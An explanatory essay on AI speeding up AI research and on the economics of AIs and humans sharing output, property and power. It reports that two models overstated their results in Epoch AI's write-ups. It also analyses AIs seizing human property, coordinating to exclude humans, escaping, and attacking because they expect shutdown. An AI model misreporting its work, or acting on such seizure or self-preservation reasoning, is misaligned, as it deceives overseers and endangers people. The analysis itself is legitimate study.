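By late 2026, AI was doing enough of the research at the leading laboratories that people were looking for its effect on progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

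The table of waiting times helps explain how both could be true. If writing code takes up 30 per cent of a research project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project goes only 1.4 times as fast. The gain is smaller if people have to check the code or wait for chips to run experiments on. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different impression the following month. In an interview that The News International reported in November 2026, he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

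METR, an independent evaluator, had access to Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of this speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully examine the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

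Yudkowsky guessed that computers ten years more advanced would have shortened Moore's law by a month or so at Intel, whereas AI's help at Anthropic appears to account for most of a doubling in the rate of progress. This is a strong feedback from AI to AI research, but how far it can go depends on how AI speeds up the work. If AI acts like extra researchers and λ is 0.5, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the original research force, and owners can keep adding more. If AI mainly saves time, it has already removed about half of the time a project used to take. To double the rate again, it would have to remove half of what is left, which may be the part it does worst.

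If the rate of progress doubles once and then holds steady, that fits the economists' models of partial automation. It would begin to resemble Yudkowsky's curve only if it doubled again, and sooner than the first time. So far AI has neither stalled nor exploded, which fits poorly with his claim that there was hardly any room in between. But he was describing an AI that improves itself, and people still take part in most of the work of improving AI.

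Epoch AI tested ability more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). The research group gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. This is consistent with METR's finding, because METR measured well-specified tasks and inventing a method is not well specified.

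On this problem, many experiments did not make up for a missing idea. A larger budget might have, and Restrepo would say that a large enough one must, but nobody knows whether it would need to be ten times as large or a million times. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already had information about the human method, so we can't tell from their results whether they could have invented it.

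## Who would own and consume what an AI economy produces

Growth models count AI as labour, capital or computing power, but in nearly all of them only people consume. They treat whatever a machine uses up as an investment people make to consume more later. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, Korinek (2018) drops this assumption and asks who would get the output if machines could take a share for themselves.

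In a later talk, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), he imagines an observer from another galaxy who finds people and machines busily interacting and cannot tell which of them is in charge. Korinek calls both of them entities. They supply work and they absorb output, meaning that they use it to maintain, improve or multiply themselves. A person absorbs food, housing and schooling, while a machine absorbs electricity, repairs and new chips. The numbers of each type change according to

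N′ₕ = Gₕ(xₕ) × Nₕ for humans
N′ₘ = Gₘ(xₘ) × Nₘ for machines

N is the number in one period, N′ the number in the next, and x the amount that each member of the type absorbs. G is the growth factor. If each person absorbs just enough for the population to replace itself, G is 1, and if they absorb so little that G is 0.9, then 100 people become 90. A further equation joins the two types, because they share a single output Y:

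xₕNₕ + xₘNₘ = Y

The mathematics is the same whether economists describe each type as pursuing its own preferences or simply as growing whenever it gets the resources, so they can use it without deciding whether a machine wants anything.

In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (2019), Korinek classed 68 per cent of American spending in 2018 as human absorption and 18 per cent, the part that statisticians call investment, as machine absorption. Machine absorption is a loss to people only if the machines go on to make more machines instead of goods for people. A bakery's new oven, for example, counts as machine absorption, but the bakery buys it to make bread that people will eat.

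### Sharing a fixed amount of land

Korinek works out a simple case with a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land or energy:

Y = Tᵅ × (AₕNₕ + AₘNₘ)¹⁻ᵅ

T is the amount of the resource and A is how much work each person or machine does. Suppose that T is 100, α is one-half, a person does one unit of work, and each person or machine needs one unit of output a year for its population to stay the same size. Without machines, 100 people produce the 100 units they need. A population of 121 people would produce only 110 units, so it would shrink.

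If a machine does no more work than a person, the land still supports only 100 workers in total, and every machine takes the place of a person. If a machine does six times as much work, the possible steady states look like this:

| Machines | People | Output | Pay for a person's work | Share of land rent that people need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 120 | 180 | 300 | 0.17 | 100% |
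| 240 | 160 | 400 | 0.13 | 70% |
| 400 | 100 | 500 | 0.10 | 36% |
| 600 | 0 | 600 | 0.08 | 0% |

The first 120 machines benefit people, because they produce more than they absorb and the land can support 80 more people. Any machines beyond that absorb more than they add, and people and machines compete again. With these numbers, machines can benefit people only if each does more than twice the work of a person.

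Even in the best case for people, a person's work earns only a sixth of what that person needs. The rest comes from owning the land, whose rent is half of all output. Korinek therefore interprets a position on this frontier as reflecting who controls the resources. With 120 machines, people may own everything, including the machines, or the machines may be free but own nothing ("emancipated but broke"). With 600, the machines own the land and produce only for one another. Korinek uses this case to reject the common belief that an economy needs human customers.

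He expects the number of people to fall towards zero as machines keep improving, unless people keep all the property, machines have no use for the resources that people live on, or machines need something that only human workers can make. Horses had none of these protections. They and people benefited each other for centuries, until farmers bought tractors and stopped breeding horses.

The population figures are not a forecast, since people in rich countries have fewer children than they can feed. But the example shows that once people's work no longer pays enough to live on, income from property has to make up the difference.

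### Machines that copy themselves too readily

People could also own everything and still have nothing to consume, as happens when mutant machines take over in Ely and Szentes's model. People there own the firms and the electricity, and can unplug any machine. Each machine's software has one setting, h. The machine uses the first h units of its output to make new machines that run the same software, and the rest to make goods for people. Machines last one period, so a machine with an h of 1 exactly replaces itself. Occasionally a copying error produces a machine with a slightly higher h.

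If buyers can read the software, they pay nothing for mutant machines with a higher h, so firms have no reason to spend electricity on making them and the mutants die out. If buyers cannot read it, a mutant with an h of 1.01 gets as much electricity as any other machine, and its descendants grow in number by 1 per cent each generation. In the only stable outcome, machines make only machines. People still own all the machines and electricity, but the price of both is zero.

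Even buyers who can measure a machine's behaviour almost perfectly can fail to stop mutants that make slightly too many copies. Suppose a sound machine makes one copy, and a meter counts each machine's copies with an error of up to 10 per cent either way, with errors becoming steadily rarer towards that limit. Buyers scrap the offspring of any machine with a reading above 1.1, since no sound machine could produce one. They catch a mutant that makes 1.05 copies one time in eight, so its line shrinks (1.05 × 0.875 = 0.92). But they catch a mutant that makes 1.01 copies only one time in 200, so its line grows (1.01 × 0.995 = 1.005). Halving a mutant's excess halves its advantage but cuts the chance of catching it to a quarter, so the line of any mutant with a small enough excess will grow.

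Ely and Szentes prove that this happens with any imperfect meter, however accurate, but they do not estimate how long it takes. In the example, the fastest-growing mutants take about 140 generations to double their share. With a meter ten times as accurate, they would take about 14,000. That could give people plenty of time to notice that they had fewer goods and correct the software, though much less if a generation lasted only an hour. The model does not let people make this correction.

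### Whether AIs would keep human property safe

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether AIs would take what people own. In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, Hanson wrote that selfish creatures' spending on policing might have to be somewhat greater than people's, "but not vastly greater", and that they could still run a global economy.

Simple arithmetic supports his point about the cost. If an AI can steal $1,000 of computer time with a one-in-ten chance of being caught, a fine of more than $10,000 makes the expected penalty larger than the gain. But the fine deters the AI only if it has that much money to lose and cannot overpower the police.

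Yudkowsky believed that AIs could keep order among themselves. In the comments that he and Hanson reprinted, he feared AIs because they would have "no trouble coordinating to cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems". AIs able to monitor and inspect one another could protect themselves without the laws that protect people.

Hanson developed his answer in 2009 in *Prefer Law to Values*, on Overcoming Bias. He compared people in a world of far more capable AIs to someone choosing a country to retire to. Retirees need reasonable prices and neighbours who respect their property, but they do not need the locals to share their values or want their skills. He thought that if AIs kept peace with people through the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on a small part of a vast income. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he criticised the philosopher David Chalmers for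 worrying too much about AIs' values. Chalmers had argued that people could not expect to survive in the long run under AIs that were merely neutral about human existence.

On 9 December 2008 Hanson wrote that future societies would refuse to enforce a system that gave most income to a few "ancients", but would probably enforce limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, to keep the peace. Yudkowsky asked him to explain how a poor majority of AIs would throw out a legal system that favoured the ancients, and what they would be thinking as they did it. Hanson said he would consider writing a post about it.

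One can reconstruct part of an answer. Suppose people own a share s of all wealth, and AIs that care only about their own wealth are thinking of dividing it among themselves. If they succeed, their holdings rise from 1 − s to 1. But suppose that breaking the law also creates a probability q that each AI later loses everything to the others. Seizure then pays only if

1 − q > 1 − s, or q < s

If people own 1 per cent of everything, a 2 per cent risk of failure is enough to deter AIs from seizing it, but if people own 90 per cent, even an 80 per cent risk is not enough. So Hanson could be right that AIs would respect small holdings and not large ones. But people own nearly everything now, and AIs might become strong enough to take it while people still own most of it.

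### Whether theft from people would frighten other AIs

Everything then depends on q, the danger that an AI brings on itself by robbing people. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it would be close to zero. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website of their 2025 book, they point out that nobody considers a farmer a thief for collecting his hens' eggs. AIs might inspect one another's minds to check that they were honest, or jointly build another AI that they all trusted. People could not take part because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a fraud. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. Few people would expect the mice to stay in charge, even though nobody could predict when the revolution would come.

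Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that q would be substantial. He notes that the other 49 American states could defeat Alaska and take its wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion. He thinks they don't mainly because the theft would make everyone else's property less secure. He expects AIs to reason the same way, even when people no longer do any useful work. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) describes that world as one where AIs do practically all the work and people live off land and companies they own.

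Assadi doubts that AIs could cooperate by reading one another's code, as simple programs can, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. One party to a treaty might hide a back door in the AI built to enforce it. He concedes that his argument fails if a single AI dominates, since it would have no other AI to fear, or if AIs become so good at coordinating that they no longer need property rights.

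Assadi's historical evidence is mixed. The Bolsheviks wrecked Russia's economy when they seized businesses and crops between 1918 and 1921, but they were robbing the producers. AIs that robbed idle landlords would not disrupt production in the same way. Assadi also discusses the American government's removal of the Cherokees in the 1830s, in breach of its treaties with them. He argues that this harmed the United States, because other tribes became less willing to negotiate and wars with them grew worse. Yet white Americans kept trusting their own property law, which is close to what Yudkowsky expects of AIs and so weakens Assadi's case.

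Assadi answers that the worst seizures of property happened when one society suddenly met another with which it shared no legal system. Amazon is far more sophisticated than a beach ice cream seller, but it does not take his cart. AIs that spent decades working alongside people in companies under human law might likewise leave people's property alone. If so, gradual progress makes people safer, and his case depends on the older question of whether one AI could get far ahead of the others. He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone at 5 to 10 per cent.

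### When trade beats seizure

People who can still do useful work have another protection, because AIs that ruined them would lose that work. Comparative advantage can make trade worthwhile even if the AI is better at everything. Suppose that in a day an AI can inspect 1,000 circuit boards or clean 100 solar panels, while a person can inspect 10 boards or clean 20 panels. The AI gives up ten inspections for each panel it cleans, while the person gives up only half an inspection.

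They can therefore both gain by trading at any rate between half a board and ten boards per panel. At two boards per panel, the person cleans 20 panels and gets 40 boards inspected, four times as many as the person could inspect alone. The AI spends 4 per cent of its day on those boards instead of the 20 per cent it would have needed to clean the panels, which leaves it time to inspect 160 more boards.

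This compares trade only with not interacting, and leaves out seizure, which Byrnes accused economics courses of neglecting. According to *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an AI able to take someone's property would seem to gain by doing so if the property's value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeded the value of anything the owner might produce with it.

Suppose the panel cleaner lives on a plot where the AI could install another machine. The table measures everything in boards inspected per day. Losses from seizure include damage, penalties and any trust lost among other AIs.

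| Situation | Value of the plot to the AI | Gain from trade | Cost of seizure | What pays best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips are scarce | 50 | 160 | 0 | Trade |
| Chips are plentiful, law is weak | 500 | 160 | 100 | Seizure |
| Chips are plentiful, law is stronger | 500 | 160 | 400 | Trade |
| A cheap robot cleans the panels, law is the same | 500 | 0 | 400 | Seizure |
| A cheap robot cleans the panels, law is stronger still | 500 | 0 | 600 | Leaving the plot alone |

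Comparative advantage affects only the third column. It gives reason to expect some gain from trade, but not a gain larger than the value of the land, water and energy a person uses. The gain from trade also shrinks as machines get cheaper. In the last row, only the law protects the owner, as in Hanson's retirement example. But an owner with that protection can do well without working. If the AI rents the plot for 300 boards a day, the owner gets far more than the 40 boards earned by cleaning panels, and the AI still gains 200.

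### Bargaining under the threat of a fight

In economic models of conflict, fighting is wasteful, so two rational sides should usually find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. Suppose people and AIs dispute property worth $100 billion, the AIs would win a fight 90 per cent of the time, and fighting would cost each side $10 billion. A fight is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 10 = $80 billion to the AIs and nothing to people. Any division that gives the AIs between $80 billion and $100 billion is better for both sides than fighting.

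This is a good reason to expect peace even between very unequal sides, but it gives little reason to expect people to keep their property. In the example, people keep at most a fifth of it, and the AIs would not have to fight for the rest because everybody can work out who would win.

Rational sides may still fight if they disagree about who would win or cannot trust each other's promises. Trust is the harder problem when one side is growing stronger. Suppose people and AIs are in dispute over $100 billion. If they fought today, each side would have an even chance of winning and would lose $10 billion in the fighting, so each could expect $40 billion. Both would therefore prefer a permanent equal split, which gives them $50 billion each. Next year, however, the AIs would win 95 per cent of the time at a cost of $5 billion to each side, and would accept nothing less than $90 billion. If the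 AIs cannot bind their future selves to the equal split, people can expect at most $10 billion next year, so they do better by attacking now. The AIs can foresee this and may attack first.

An AI that could prove its intentions would solve the problem, as long as people could understand the proof. If other AIs could understand it but people couldn't, the ability to prove intentions would help AIs make deals with one another and leave people out.

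### The case for giving AIs legal rights

Existing law makes the conflict worse, according to Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. An AI is its developer's property, and the developer may retrain it or switch it off at will. An AI with goals of its own would therefore expect people to stop it from pursuing them. Salib and Goldstein count this as an attack, and illustrate the choice with made-up payoffs:

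| | AIs attack | AIs do not attack |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
| People do not attack | People 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one over repair data, so both sides attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. Threatening the AIs with punishment makes little difference, because they already expect to be switched off.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough. With these payoffs, people could control the AIs but give up 1,500 of their 5,000 to treat them better. The AIs would prefer that 1,500 to the 1,000 they get from fighting, and people would prefer their remaining 3,500 to the 3,000 they get from leaving the AIs alone. But if controlling the AIs were worth only 3,999, people could not give up an amount that satisfied both sides. The AIs would also have reason to doubt any promise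 of better treatment, since every improvement would leave people with less.

One proposal would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations already can. People might, for example, supply an AI with computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Nobody could enforce a contract in which humans and AIs agreed not to destroy each other, because the victims could not sue. But courts can enforce billions of small exchanges, and each one gives both sides more to lose from a war.

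Suppose trade is worth 200 a year to each side, and each values next year's gains about 5 per cent less than this year's. All future trade is worth about 4,000 to each side, which raises the payoff from peace to 7,000, and neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects an attack still does better to attack, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Legal rights therefore make peace possible but don't rule out war. Salib and Goldstein accept that much depends on what each side expects, and think a clear law could help both sides expect peace.

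The weak point is the 5,000 that a victorious AI receives. If the AI could use the captured land and computers to make whatever it had bought from people, it would lose nothing when trade ended, and the 5,000 would be too low. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument mainly to AIs within a broad range around human ability, and agree that far more powerful ones might not need anything from people. But they think trade could last longer than most people expect. They note that small cleaner fish swim safely into the mouths of predators that could eat them, because the predators benefit from having their teeth cleaned.

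Giving AIs legal rights may have other uses. According to *Consider granting AIs freedom*, AIs with goals of their own would want more autonomy, and might seek it by escaping or by asking for legal rights. Fines can also deter an AI that owns property. Assadi adds that a company whose AIs could keep their wages would have to build AIs that chose to repay the cost of training them, which would encourage the company to give them the right goals. But the company might instead train them to hand over everything they earned, in which case they would own property in name only.

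Korinek's model suggests a more serious objection. One of his three conditions for human survival is that people keep all the property, but an AI that can own things can buy land. Suppose AIs start with 1 per cent of the world's wealth and reinvest all of a 20 per cent annual return, while people spend enough of their returns that their wealth grows by only 3 per cent a year. After about 30 years, the AIs will own half of all wealth without having stolen anything. People will be about 2.4 times as rich as before, but they may be able to buy less food if AIs have bid up land and energy prices by a larger factor.

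Korinek considers guaranteeing people an income, steering technology towards machines that benefit them, and reserving some property for humans. Reserving property could be combined with the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, so that AIs could own chips and companies but not farmland. AIs might well want the farmland anyway, but a reserve worth 1 per cent of the world's wealth would tempt them much less than the 90 per cent or more that people own today, provided that the AIs still had some reason to fear one another.
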